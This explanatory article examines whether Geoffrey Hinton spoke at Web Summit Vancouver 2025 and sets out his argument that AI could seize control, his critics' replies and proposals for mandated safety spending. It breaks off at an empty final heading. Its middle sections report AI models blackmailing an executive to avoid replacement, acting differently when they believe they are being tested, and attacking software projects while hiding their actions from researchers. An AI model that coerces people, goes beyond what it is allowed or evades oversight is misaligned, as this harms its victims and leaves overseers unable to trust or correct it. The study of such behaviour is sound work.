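# Geoffrey Hinton and the first Web Summit Vancouver (May 2025)

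## What the record shows about Hinton and the Vancouver event

There is no known recording, transcript or first-hand report of an interview with Geoffrey Hinton at the first Web Summit Vancouver, a technology conference that the Dublin company Web Summit held from 27 to 30 May 2025. Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate who warns that AI systems could escape human control, was due to lecture in London on the last day of the conference. He had spoken in June 2023 and June 2024 at Collision, the Toronto conference that the Vancouver event replaced. Anyone who remembers or cites a Vancouver interview is probably thinking of one of those occasions. However, the public record of the Vancouver programme is incomplete, so he could still have appeared there.

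### Hinton's background

Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. He took a degree in experimental psychology at Cambridge in 1970 and a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh in 1978, according to a biography from the Royal Institution, a London body that runs public science lectures. He works on artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections. He was one of the researchers who introduced backpropagation, a method for working out how much each connection contributed to an error so that the program can correct itself, according to *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, a University of Bristol page about a talk he gave there in 2025.

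The Bristol talk began with a tiny language model from 1985. The model turned each word into a pattern of active features, let those features interact to predict the features of the next word, and used its prediction error to adjust its connections. It stored no sentences, yet it could complete sentences it had not been trained on. Hinton regards today's large language models as its descendants. These are neural networks trained to predict text, and they are the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT.

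From 2013 to 2023 Hinton worked half-time for Google, which had bought his company DNNresearch. According to Fortune, he left because he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for work that made machine learning with neural networks possible. Journalists often call him the "godfather of AI", and Web Summit prints the nickname under his name where other speakers have a job title.

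### From Collision to Web Summit Vancouver

Web Summit's North American conference, Collision, moved from New Orleans to Toronto in 2019, according to Look's *Web Summit descends on Vancouver* (2025), published by the Canadian business site The Logic. By 2023 the Toronto contract was nearing its end, and a group of public bodies and tourism and technology organisations from British Columbia set out to bring the event west. Levitt, Vancouver's deputy city manager, told the city council in *RESPONSE REQUIRED* (2025) that the group had sent Web Summit a letter of intent in December 2023. The council approved its share of the funding in April 2024. Web Summit announced the move to Vancouver that June and renamed the conference.

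Some records call the Vancouver event Collision because they predate its change of name. The council's decision of April 2024 refers throughout to a "Collision Conference" in Vancouver for 2025 to 2027, though the event was never held there under that name. Global News, reporting from the last Toronto edition, said the conference would move to Vancouver the next year and named Hinton among that week's speakers.

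The Vancouver event was much smaller than its predecessor, Collision. Web Summit (2025) counted 15,727 attendees, compared with more than 37,800 at the last Collision. The number of speakers fell from 570 to about 250.

### The evidence on whether he appeared

The best evidence is the Royal Institution's calendar, which listed Hinton as the speaker for a Discourse, one of its formal Friday evening lectures, on 30 May 2025. The lecture, "Digital intelligence vs biological intelligence", was due to start at 7.30pm before an audience in the theatre, with a livestream. That is 11.30am in Vancouver, in the middle of the conference's last day. Web Summit's page for *The AI-powered startup*, one of that morning's sessions, gives a finishing time of 11.10am.

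A calendar entry shows only what was planned, and the institution reserves the right to change its speakers. But the University of Bristol describes Hinton's lecture there on Monday 2 June in the past tense. It had announced the talk in *Hear from the ‘Godfather of AI’*, for 6pm in the Wills Memorial Building, with all tickets gone. Two engagements in England within four days fit a single trip, so the Bristol lecture makes it more credible that he kept the first engagement.

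Hinton is also absent from four press reports from Vancouver. BetaKit's *Web Summit Vancouver’s opening night offers thoughtful critiques and alternatives* (2025) focuses on two speakers: Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who argues that large language models cannot reason, and Jay Graber, chief executive of the social network Bluesky. Look describes the same two talks. The Western Standard, a Canadian news site, also previewed the rest of the week and highlighted Marcus, Graber, the philosopher Cornel West, the Cloudflare co-founder Michelle Zatlyn and the investor Jack Selby. Future Nexus' trade newsletter *Web Summit Dispatch* (2025) dealt mainly with the moral debate over AI. A reporter writing about the dangers of AI on 28 May would have had an obvious reason to mention Hinton if they knew he would be on stage later that week.

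Hinton's absence from two of Web Summit's own speaker lists is harder to weigh. *Meet our first 50 speakers*, published before the event, does not include him, and neither does a later selection of 25 names that Web Summit presented as 2025 speakers. The lists overlap and together name 55 people, a little over a fifth of the roughly 250 who spoke. If the names were a random sample, his absence would mean very little.

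The advertised speakers are not a random sample, because organisers put the names that sell tickets at the top. Web Summit had done this with Hinton a year earlier, listing him first among the top speakers in its press release from Collision 2024. By May 2025 he also had a Nobel Prize. The company probably would not have advertised Qualcomm's chief marketing officer and left out Hinton unless he was not coming or agreed to come very late.

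Individual session pages add a little evidence. Web Summit's *Prioritizing the sustainable development of AI* covers a main-stage panel on 28 May where one might expect to find Hinton, but he is not listed. The speakers were the investor Sven Strohband, Raquel Urtasun of the self-driving company Waabi and Lauren Goode of the magazine WIRED. The session on the morning of 30 May was about cloud computing for startups, and he is not among its listed speakers either. A search for videos of the Vancouver talks found none of Hinton, but this is weak evidence because a search can miss a video and an organiser may not publish every session.

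Hinton could still have spoken at the Vancouver event. If he gave the London lecture in person, he could not have been on stage in Vancouver on the Friday, but he could have spoken there on 27 or 28 May, or even during the day on 29 May before taking an overnight flight. He could also have spoken by video link. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI* records that he gave a keynote remotely that February to a conference in Paris of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Or he could have spoken at a side event. Levitt's memo to the council mentions numerous side events run by investors, foreign delegations and firms, some with no formal tie to Web Summit, and the official speaker lists would not cover a conversation at one of them.

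These possibilities are more plausible if such an interview could easily have gone unnoticed. Organisations in British Columbia that backed the conference later counted 3,376 media mentions of it in 1,627 outlets, a figure Levitt (2026) reported to the council in *ACTION REQUIRED*. With that much coverage, a main-stage interview with a Nobel laureate on whether machines will take control should have left records that are easy to find. A short remote appearance at a side event might not have. The case that Hinton did not appear at all is therefore weaker than the case that he gave no main-stage interview, and both rest on partial lists and press reports. The complete schedule would settle whether he appeared on the official stages.

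### A likely source of confusion

No one has traced a specific mistaken claim to its origin, so this is inference, but Web Summit's websites made a mistake easy. Before the company had a programme for Vancouver, visitors who looked for the schedule on the Vancouver site found Web Summit's *Explore the Collision 2024 schedule*. It promised the Vancouver 2025 schedule soon and showed only one speaker, Hinton. Although the heading and the caption to his photograph both named Collision, a hasty reader might have thought he would be speaking in Vancouver.

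A second page on the same site combined material from three years. On it, Web Summit offered a magazine for download and listed speakers from Vancouver 2025. Lower down, the page showed the 2023 photograph of Hinton beside his call, made in Toronto in June 2024, for governments to force AI companies to run safety experiments. A reader skimming the page could easily have thought that Hinton spoke at the Vancouver event and made the call there.

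The Vancouver site also carried Harris's *Here's what you missed at Collision 2024*, a recap of the last Toronto conference. It opens with Hinton's interview and advertises Vancouver 2025 above and below the highlights. Someone who copied a quotation from it and noted only the website would have a Vancouver source for a Toronto remark. More recently, Web Summit listed Hinton on its page for the 2027 edition among people who have spoken at its events, without saying which ones. Collision's old website also carried the list of the first 50 Vancouver speakers.

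News coverage may have helped link Hinton to the Vancouver event. On 28 April 2025, a month before the Vancouver conference, Fortune published an article by Nolan (2025), *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, on Hinton's fear that AI could take control of people. The quotations came from a television interview, but the photograph above them came from Collision. Four weeks after the Vancouver conference, Hinton did appear on stage at the first Toronto Tech Week.

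### Appearances with a documented date and place

Several of Hinton's public appearances from these years have a source close to the event. The Star's *‘Godfather of AI’ urges governments to stop machine takeover* (2023), an agency report from Toronto, covers his first Collision talk. Web Summit's *Governments should force AI firms to run ‘lots of safety experiments’* (2024) is the organiser's own long account of the second, with many direct quotations, and identifies the interviewer as the author Stephen Marche. Brook Silva-Braga conducted the television interview that Fortune drew on, at the Toronto offices of the investment firm Radical Ventures, and CBS (2025) broadcast it on 26 April.

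At Toronto Tech Week, Hinton gave a lecture and then talked with Nick Frosst, who co-founded the AI company Cohere and was Hinton's first hire at Google Brain. Kalvapalle (2025) describes the evening in *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*. The date comes from the University of Toronto's advance notice, *Toronto Tech Week*.

| Date | Event and place | Interviewer or format | Best source |
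|---|---|---|---|
| 28 June 2023 | Collision, Toronto | Session on the main stage | The Star |
| 19 June 2024 | Collision, Toronto | Interview by Stephen Marche on the main stage | Web Summit |
| 6 February 2025 | International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Paris | Keynote, given remotely | Schwartz Reisman Institute |
| 26 April 2025 (broadcast) | Radical Ventures, Toronto | Television interview by Brook Silva-Braga | CBS |
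| 30 May 2025 | Royal Institution, London | Lecture (advance billing) | Royal Institution |
| 2 June 2025 | University of Bristol | Lecture | University of Bristol |
| 25 June 2025 | Toronto Tech Week, Convocation Hall | Lecture, then conversation with Nick Frosst | Kalvapalle |

The 2024 interview with Marche is the first place to look for a Hinton statement attributed to the Vancouver event. It covers both the loss of human control and the duties of AI companies, and Web Summit reused it to promote the event.

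A few terms recur in Hinton's talks and his critics' replies. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running code or using websites. A sub-goal is an intermediate aim that a system adopts to help it reach an existing goal. For example, an agent asked to book a trip may first try to get access to the traveller's calendar. Superintelligence means AI that is much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A takeover is an outcome in which people have lost decisive control over what happens to AI systems. Safety research is work meant to make AI systems behave as intended and to find out when they will not. Companies define safety research differently, so two companies doing much the same work can report very different spending on it.

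## Could AI systems take control? Hinton's argument and his critics

Hinton thinks an AI system could take control from people without being malicious. In his 2024 interview at Collision, he argued that a system could do so because control would make it easier to do what people asked. Some of his critics think current systems are too unreliable for this to be the main worry. Others accept that AI carries risks but think he exaggerates them or that his estimate of the odds has no scientific basis.

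### The sub-goal argument

Hinton's argument, as Web Summit quoted it, starts from the fact that an AI agent must be able to create sub-goals, because it would be of little use if it could not work out intermediate steps for itself.

Hinton next argues that one sub-goal, getting more control, helps with almost everything. An agent trying to cut a company's costs, for example, could do more if it could approve the company's payments. Philosophers call the general idea instrumental convergence, meaning that systems with very different final goals have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. In a July 2025 interview included in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton added self-preservation as another such sub-goal, since an agent that no longer exists cannot finish its task. He said the system would work this out from its other goals rather than have it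 as an instinct.

A system much more capable than people may conclude that it could achieve what they want more efficiently by taking control from them. Hinton thinks this could happen even if the system is benevolent and understands its instructions. At Collision, he imagined asking an AI to stop climate change. The obvious solution is to get rid of people, but he expected a smart system to realise that nobody meant that.

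*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that Hinton made the same point in September 2026. He said a moderately intelligent agent might try to reduce carbon dioxide by removing people, while a really smart one would see that the aim was a better world for people. He thought a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when its mission required it, but he expected that to happen often because taking control is "the way to get stuff done". He also said that today's systems mainly pursue whatever goal they have, rather than human well-being.

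Self-interest would make things worse. At Collision Hinton said that an agent with any self-interest would want more data centres to become smarter and serve its interests better. Systems would then compete for resources, and evolution would favour the most aggressive competitors. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* that by late May 2026 Hinton was also worried about competition between companies. Hinton argued that competition between warring bands of chimps had left humans loyal to their own group and nasty to others, and that a race to build the smartest AI would probably produce systems that are not nice to people. This second argument does not require AI systems to have interests of their own, only that companies put capability ahead of everything else when they choose what to build.

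Hinton's argument is weakest where it moves from "control would help" to "the system will take it". Many tasks are small, and an agent that books a trip gains nothing from a second data centre. Trying to seize control is also risky, since people may notice and shut the system down. Developers can train agents to stay within limits, and that training might outweigh the advantages of breaking them. Hinton's argument gives a reason to expect some pressure towards control, but we cannot determine how strong that pressure is by reasoning alone.

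### Why digital systems might overtake people

The argument also assumes that AI will become much more capable than people. According to the University of Bristol, Hinton gave two reasons in his Bristol lecture why digital networks have an advantage over brains. One is that they can outlast their hardware. A network's knowledge is in its connection strengths, or weights, so if one computer is destroyed, anyone who has stored the weights can run the same network on another. But people who hold every copy of the weights can still delete them, so this advantage matters most for a takeover if a system can copy itself somewhere its operators do not control.

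The other advantage is that copies of a network can pool what they learn. Each copy trains on different data, and the copies then average their weights. Suppose there are two copies of a network with only two weights, which both start at 0 and should both be 1. Copy A sees only data that teach it the first weight, and copy B sees only data that teach it the second. After each round of training, the copies average their weights and continue from the result.

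| Round | Copy A after training | Copy B after training | Average, used by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | (0.75, 0.75) |
| 3 | (1, 0.75) | (0.75, 1) | (0.875, 0.875) |

The first average contains only half of what each copy learned, but the remaining error halves with every round. Copy A ends up with a nearly correct second weight although it was never trained on the data for it. Real systems have far more weights, and they often share gradients (the proposed changes to the weights) instead of the weights.

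People cannot do this because no two brains have the same connections. They have to use language, and Hinton told his July 2025 interviewer that a sentence carries only about 100 bits of information. Copies of a network with a trillion weights can exchange trillions of bits at a time. This comparison probably overstates the difference in useful knowledge, since much of what the copies exchange may be redundant, but it helps explain how one chatbot can know far more facts than any person. Sharing weights supports Hinton's claim about capability, but it doesn't give a system a motive to take control. His explanation of the motive depends on the sub-goal argument.

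### Hinton's estimates of the risk

In April 2025 Hinton put the chance that AI systems will take over at 10% to 20%, which he called a "wild guess", as Nolan reported. He was more confident that the probability was between 1% and 99%, and thought nearly all experts would agree. In the July interview he more or less agreed with a 20% chance of catastrophe within 20 years, and clarified that he meant everyone dying. He said all such numbers were gut feelings.

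The figure has hardly changed since then. In June 2026, Lichtenberg gave Hinton's estimate as a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within 30 years. That August, Hinton told CNN that estimates like his were still a wild guess because there was too little evidence to calculate a precise probability (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). Asked in November whether AI might really exterminate mankind, he gave no number but said there was "a significant chance of that" (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

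Some of these estimates are for an AI takeover and others are for human extinction. At Collision, Hinton described a good outcome in which a superintelligence runs everything and keeps people as something like pets. Since a takeover could happen without extinction, it should be the more likely of the two, yet the same range has been used for both. The numbers could be consistent if most takeovers ended in extinction. But given how Hinton describes them, it seems better to read them as a rough statement that the risk is far too large to ignore and far from certain.

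### What his critics say

Gary Marcus, who spoke on the opening night in Vancouver, thinks Hinton credits language models with abilities they lack. BetaKit quoted Marcus calling them "auto-complete on steroids" and saying that their intelligence is an illusion. On this view, a model produces true and invented statements by the same process of prediction, and more training data will not solve the problem. Marcus said some of the danger "comes from the stupidity", and he saw the dangers as large-scale misinformation, cybercrime and giving a person or machine power they should not have.

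This is a serious objection to the claim that current systems could take over. Taking control from people who resist would require many steps, and a system that makes things up would probably fail at one of them. As an illustration, if each of 50 steps had a 95% chance of success and one failure ended the attempt, the plan would work less than 8% of the time. A system that can notice and correct its mistakes would do better. But an unreliable system can also do a lot of harm because people trust it, so someone who agrees with Marcus can worry a great deal about AI and still think that Hinton is worrying about the wrong thing.

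Marcus also rejects Hinton's description of AI systems as beings. According to Lichtenberg, Marcus replied in 2026 that researchers are creating "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of actual beings. Lichtenberg suggests that much of the urgency disappears if Marcus is right, but the sub-goal argument requires only that a system choose effective means to a goal, whether or not it is conscious.

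Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has raised a related objection. Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed both men in July 2025, summarised it for Hinton by saying that language models learn mostly from text, have no model of the world and cannot plan, and that they would be dangerous only if someone designed bad intentions into them. Hinton replied that AI was improving in all these areas. He thought the sub-goal argument explained how a system could come to act against people's interests without anyone intending it.

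Nick Frosst's disagreement with Hinton is narrower. At Toronto Tech Week in June 2025, he accepted that AI safety matters but disputed the extent and nature of the risks, according to Kalvapalle. For example, BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton says AI companies resistant to “regulations with teeth”* reports that Hinton predicted language models would find creative new ways to get people's passwords, while Frosst thought it unlikely that they would hack passwords. Frosst builds language models for businesses, so he has both a commercial interest in the dispute and direct experience of what the models can and cannot do.

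In September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that Hinton's 10% estimate was "not grounded on science" and that coming from a scientist did not make it scientific. Scribner reports that Huang also thought such predictions do harm, for instance by scaring young people away from college. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, he also said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. In the same interview, however, he said that AI labs that lack control should not ship their products.

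Hinton answered in October that he was pointing to a serious risk and not predicting anything specific. If you heard that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, he said, you would not get on. He added that people had recently dismissed as science fiction the idea that rogue agents would learn to talk to each other, and that this had since happened.

The bus comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks a 10% risk is too small to matter. It does not answer Huang's main complaint that nobody has shown the risk to be 10%, a point Hinton has conceded more than once. Staying off a bus is also a small sacrifice, whereas giving up AI would mean losing benefits that Hinton himself expects, especially in medicine. Still, the lack of good evidence for 10% does not show that the risk is near zero.

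Huang's claim about Hinton's record is too strong, but Hinton did get at least one well-known forecast wrong. In 2016 he expected AI to interpret most medical images within about five years, and he has since said he was off by a factor of about three. That error is a reason to distrust his dates, but it is weaker evidence about whether the changes he expects will eventually come.

The disagreements that seem to matter most are whether language models can reason and whether capable agents seek control when it would help them. The first matters because a system that cannot reason is unlikely to outwit people. There is now some evidence on both questions.

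### Can language models reason?

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper by Apple researchers, seemed to support Marcus's claim in Vancouver that language models cannot reason, because the reasoning models it tested failed once the logic problems became hard enough. Hinton thought people were drawing the wrong lesson. He said that a young adult might solve easy problems, struggle with harder ones and give up on the hardest, and we would conclude that they were not very good at reasoning, not that they could not reason at all.

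Work in mathematics since then has strengthened Hinton's side. In December 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a solution to the invariant subspace problem. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains the background. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation has an eigenvector, a direction that the transformation only rescales. The line through it is an invariant subspace, meaning that the transformation maps it into itself. Mathematicians had wanted to know for decades whether something similar holds in infinite dimensions, specifically whether every bounded linear operator on a separable Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

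An internal Claude model proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator without a nontrivial invariant subspace. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the formal version, written for the proof checker Lean. The rebuilt version passed three separate checking programs. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces, which matters because mathematicians already had counterexamples for the wider class of Banach spaces.

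This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that such systems cannot reason at all. The model could not have copied the answer from its training text, because nobody had solved the problem. It may have combined known techniques, but human mathematicians do that too. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but something else has to come up with the construction.

Marcus's most recent detailed reply is about a different proof. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends a famous conjecture from 1859. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. The title plays on "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for language models.

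Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing but thought many people had misread it. Alpöge had guided the models for months, and Marcus did not believe that current AI could have succeeded alone. The work also relied on Lean and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, and other fields have nothing like them. He compared the result to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, an impressive use of brute force that did not generalise to much else.

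Marcus's point about human guidance does not easily apply to the invariant subspace problem, because Anthropic credits the proof to the model. His point about generality is stronger. Marcus (2026) had already complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that OpenAI disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate when it released a large batch of results in October. He argued that without this information, nobody could tell whether the system was a step towards general intelligence or just a clever use of Lean in a field where computers can verify answers. Similarly, one successful proof shows that a model can reason well, but not how often it fails or how well it reasons about anything else.

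Hinton expects the ability to spread. In late May 2026 he argued that AI can improve at mathematics by making its own conjectures and testing them, much as AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, improved by generating its own games. He suggested that language models could improve in a similar way, without much new data, by finding contradictions among their beliefs and learning from them. This is plausible, but a model that finds a contradiction still has to work out which belief is false. A proof can settle that in mathematics, but there may be no quick test in business or politics.

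Outside mathematics, some skills are easier to check than others. A model can often check within seconds whether it has broken into a computer, but it cannot easily check whether a plan to deceive a government would work. If progress depends on quick, reliable feedback, models may improve at hacking sooner than at most other skills a takeover would require.

### Do capable agents seek control?

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues, 2025), a study published by Anthropic, tested how 16 models from several developers behaved under threat of replacement. The models were in charge of email at a fictional company. In the best-known test, the model had the goal of promoting American competitiveness. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model with a system that had a different goal. Nobody told the model to use this information.

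Most of the models tried blackmail in at least some runs. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Hinton has cited such behaviour as evidence for his argument. In July 2025 he said that a model had picked up the idea of blackmailing an engineer from text on the internet, without being trained to do it, and had used it because it could not achieve its goals if someone turned it off.

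The experiment shows that models can choose harmful means to stay in operation without being told to. But the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect their goals, so the percentages do not measure how often a model would do this in ordinary use. The researchers knew of no such case outside experiments. Some models may also have treated the situation as a story and played the threatened AI, which would fit Marcus's description of them as interactive fiction. That would change the explanation for the behaviour, but it would not make a real blackmail attempt less harmful to the victim.

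A model's behavior may also depend on whether it believes the situation is real. In a further test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it said it thought the scenario was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in an evaluation. This comparison does not prove that the belief caused the difference, or that the tests understate the danger, because the runs were grouped by what the model said and may have differed in other ways.

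Events in 2026 provided evidence from outside simulations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, described one of its own cases in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). During a cybersecurity test that July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute, which had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, reported that no harm resulted.

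The institute then replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person. The model attacked no less often, although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. So a failure to understand the harm does not seem to explain the behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes it hard to know how much safer they are.

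In a second case, also from July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents carried out a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton says the agents had been told to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and that they learned to collaborate and conspired to hide their actions from researchers. Ma reports that in September OpenAI disclosed more hacks, some of which took place after it had added safeguards.

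These incidents make Frosst's doubts about hacking look too optimistic, though neither account describes agents stealing passwords. They also fit the early steps of Hinton's argument quite well, since agents working on a task used deception and went beyond what people had allowed. They are much weaker evidence for the later steps, because an agent that breaks into a computer to finish a task may have no use for control afterward, and neither account describes an attempt to gain lasting power over people.

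Artificial scenarios are still useful because researchers can change one detail at a time and repeat a test hundreds of times without hurting anyone. They can find out which models resist replacement and whether new training reduces the behaviour. Estimating the probability of a takeover from these scenarios is much harder, because it depends on whether a system could acquire resources, avoid detection and keep operating while people tried to stop it. A test that ends when the model sends a threatening email doesn't measure any of these abilities.

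## Should governments make AI companies spend more on safety?

Hinton thinks people could still do a lot to avoid losing control of AI. But he told Kennedy in November 2026 that not nearly enough effort was going into how to live with a superintelligence, and he doubts that companies will make that effort voluntarily. He said at Collision in 2024 that governments should force companies to run "lots of safety experiments" once they had systems nearly as intelligent as people. Web Summit reported that he thought only governments were powerful enough to make the big companies invest significantly in this.

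### Why companies might spend too little

Hinton's explanation is mainly about incentives. He told Fortune (2025) that short-term profits drive research for the owners of AI companies, while the researchers want to solve problems that interest them. In his view, neither group starts by asking what will happen to humanity.

Economists would call this an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no say in the decision. Suppose a company could spend $1 billion on safety research that would prevent $10 billion of expected harm, but only $500 million of that harm would fall on the company itself. The company could expect to lose $500 million by funding the research, even though society as a whole would come out $9 billion ahead. Competition makes this worse, because a company that pays for the research may fall behind one that does not.

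Companies have some reasons to spend on safety. Customers don't want an agent that deletes their files, and a company whose model breaks into someone else's computers may face lawsuits and bad publicity. These incentives work best for harms that are quick, visible and easy to trace. They are much weaker for an AI takeover, because a lawsuit afterwards would do little to help.

At Toronto Tech Week in June 2025, Hinton compared big AI companies to oil companies and said they did not want "regulations with teeth". The incentives are similar, since oil companies also keep the profits while other people bear much of the damage. But scientists can measure carbon dioxide and many of its effects, and nobody has a comparable measurement of the risk of an AI takeover. That makes it much harder for a regulator to decide how much an AI company should spend to reduce the risk.

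Two months earlier, Hinton had complained that the companies were lobbying for less regulation when there was hardly any. Nolan quotes his conclusion that the public must pressure governments. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, however, reports that the companies all said safety was important and supported regulation in general, but had mostly opposed the specific rules lawmakers proposed.

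In 2026 Hinton told a conference in Geneva that opponents of regulation describe unregulated AI as an accelerator and regulation as a brake. "They want a very fast car with no steering wheel," he said, according to an Agence France-Presse report carried by Black Belt News Network. This is a fair reply to the claim that rules can only slow things down, because a rule may change what companies build more than how fast they build it. However, some of the measures Hinton supports would slow development. Kennedy puts him in the "slow it down, fast" camp, and Fortune (2025) reported that Hinton signed a call in October 2025 to ban the development of superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable.

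### The proposal to spend a third on safety

The best-known target for safety spending comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Hinton co-signed in October 2023 (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). The paper called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. *Science* published a version in May 2024, but Sorensen (2023), in *Geoffrey Hinton talks "responsible AI" at a packed Convocation Hall event*, confirms that the call was already in the original.

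Bengio and colleagues made the proposal as an appeal and did not ask governments to write the figure into law. They argued from the size of the stakes and did not calculate what the research would cost. They admitted that nobody knew whether technical work could solve the problems in time, but thought more research might make progress because people had done comparatively little on many of them.

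Hinton has since used other measures. In April 2025 he told CBS that companies should use "like a third" of their computing power for safety research. In Geneva he said that "maybe one percent" of work on AI went into making it safer, which he called crazy. Safety's share can differ considerably depending on whether it is measured by budget, computing power or work. For example, if safety research needs many people and few chips, a company might devote 10% of its budget but only 3% of its computing power to it.

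If 1% were also the share of budgets, a company with a research and development budget of $9 billion would spend $90 million on safety, compared with $3 billion under the one-third proposal. But Hinton's 1% sounds like a rough impression. The 2023 paper includes a similar estimate, that 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. The share of budgets may be different, though, because companies do not publish all their research and some papers cost far more than others.

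A company might also struggle to use 33 times as much money well, at least in the first few years. It would need researchers with the right skills, many of whom now work on making models more capable. Moving them to safety research would slow that work, which some supporters of the proposal would welcome but most companies would not.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a theoretical paper, suggests that companies could avoid some of this trade-off. It models a lab that divides its computing power between improving its AI, safety research and serving customers during a period of rapid progress. The lab gets nearly all the available benefit by taking computing power for safety from customers, mostly early in the period, without cutting other research. In the baseline version, the lab is allowed to withhold 11.5% of the services customers would otherwise have received.

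This result assumes that how much a lab learns about safety depends on the share of its computing power it devotes to safety, not the amount. If the amount matters, a fast-growing lab could learn more every year while its share stayed at 1%. A fixed target of one third would then be too crude, since the right share would depend on the lab's size and the difficulty of the remaining problems.

### What companies actually spend

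CBS News asked the AI labs discussed in its report how much of their computing power they used for safety research, and none gave a number. No major AI company appears to have published an audited figure since. Hinton's estimate of 1% therefore remains unconfirmed, though companies that consider it unfair could publish a more accurate figure.

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI publicly promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem of controlling superintelligence, over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible, that the team had never received anything close to that. Because the promised amount was fixed, its share of OpenAI's computing power would also shrink as the total grew. If the total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of it.

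Any figure would also depend on what counts as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions can make it safer, but also makes it a better product. Security that stops thieves from copying a model's weights protects both the public and the company's investment. The table below shows how much the definition could matter for an invented company with a $9 billion budget.

| What the company counts as safety | Total spending | Share of budget |
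|---|---:|---:|
| Research on keeping control of advanced AI | $90 million | 1% |
| The above, plus tests for dangerous abilities | $270 million | 3% |
| The above, plus work on reliability and bias | $1.8 billion | 20% |
| The above, plus security and monitoring for misuse | $3 billion | 33% |

Bengio and colleagues used a fairly broad definition, which covered bias and unpredictable behaviour in new situations as well as loss of control. By a definition like theirs, the invented company would already spend at least 20%. So if Hinton had a narrower kind of work in mind, comparing his 1% with the target of one third may exaggerate the gap.

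Outside assessments have mostly looked at what companies do, not what they spend. In the summer 2025 *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got above a D for existential safety, which includes planning to keep very capable systems under control. Independent experts assigned the grades, relying partly on what the companies chose to disclose. The grades support Hinton's view that companies are badly prepared, but they cannot show how much more money would help.

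### Requiring evidence of safety

A government could avoid much of this accounting problem by requiring evidence that a system is safe. Bengio and colleagues wanted developers to produce safety cases, which are structured arguments already used in industries such as aviation. In a safety case, the developer identifies possible hazards, explains what it has done about them, and gives evidence that the system will not cross certain red lines. Regulators would set the acceptable level of risk, have experts check the argument, and hold the developer liable if its claims later proved false. The company would have to spend whatever share of its budget it needed to make a convincing argument.

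Hinton supported a similar idea in October 2026. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese report on his interview with the podcast host Nayeema Raza, says that he wanted advanced AI to be approved much as the US approves new drugs, with the developer having to show that a product is safe before selling it. The idea had come up at a closed briefing for US senators that he attended. He thought there might be only a year or two left to prepare. He also said that AI development would not stop and that people should not refuse to use AI because of the risks.

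The comparison with drugs has a serious weakness. A drug trial can follow patients for a set period and count the side effects, but Bengio and colleagues warned that AI tests can reveal a dangerous ability without reliably ruling one out. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. A regulator might therefore approve a dangerous model, or ask for proof that no company could provide. However, companies often make the same judgement now, using the same imperfect tests, and they stand to profit from the release.

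### The case against compulsion

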